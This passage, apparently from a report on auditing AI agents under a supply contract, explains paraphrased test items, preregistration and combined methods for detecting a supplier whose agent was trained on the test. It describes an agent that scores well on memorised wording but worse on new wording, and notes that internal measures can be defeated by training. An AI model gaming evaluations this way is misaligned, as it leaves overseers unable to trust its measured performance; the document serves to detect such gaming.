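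Fresh paraphrases take less work and help detect memorised wording. If the baseline agent reports a set of delays 80% of the time in both the original and new wordings, but the updated agent reports them 95% of the time in the original wording and 70% in the new one, the supplier has probably trained on the test. Paraphrases won't catch an agent that has learned the right answer to a three-day delay in any wording but mishandles a four-day one. A careless paraphrase can also change the facts, so someone has to check each one.

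Preregistration means recording the limit, the number of cases, the exclusion rules and the analysis before seeing any results. Writing the plan is almost the only extra work. Williams and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses, including that their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour stayed as common as before. They reported that their results didn't support that hypothesis. Without the plan, they could have reported only the comparisons that favoured the method. However, a plan can be biased if one firm writes it alone, and it may not cover events such as the retirement of a model during a test.

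Combining methods makes gaming harder because the supplier would have to skew the results of several of them in the same way. OpenAI combines fixed tests, observation of real use and automated auditors that search for failures. Anthropic also relies on several lines of argument because it doubts that more realistic tests will be enough, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Measures of the model's internals can add to the evidence, but people or training can defeat them too. For the delivery clause, private cases, replayed messages and the record of actual notices would make a reasonable combination. If the agent reported 80% of three-day delays in the private cases and replayed messages but 60% in the record of actual notices, the difference would need an explanation.

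Each extra method costs money, adds another chance of a false alarm, and gives a firm that wants to leave the contract more results to choose from. The firms should decide in advance what happens when the methods disagree. For example, they could agree that one alarm leads to a second test on new cases and that only a repeated finding leads to a review.
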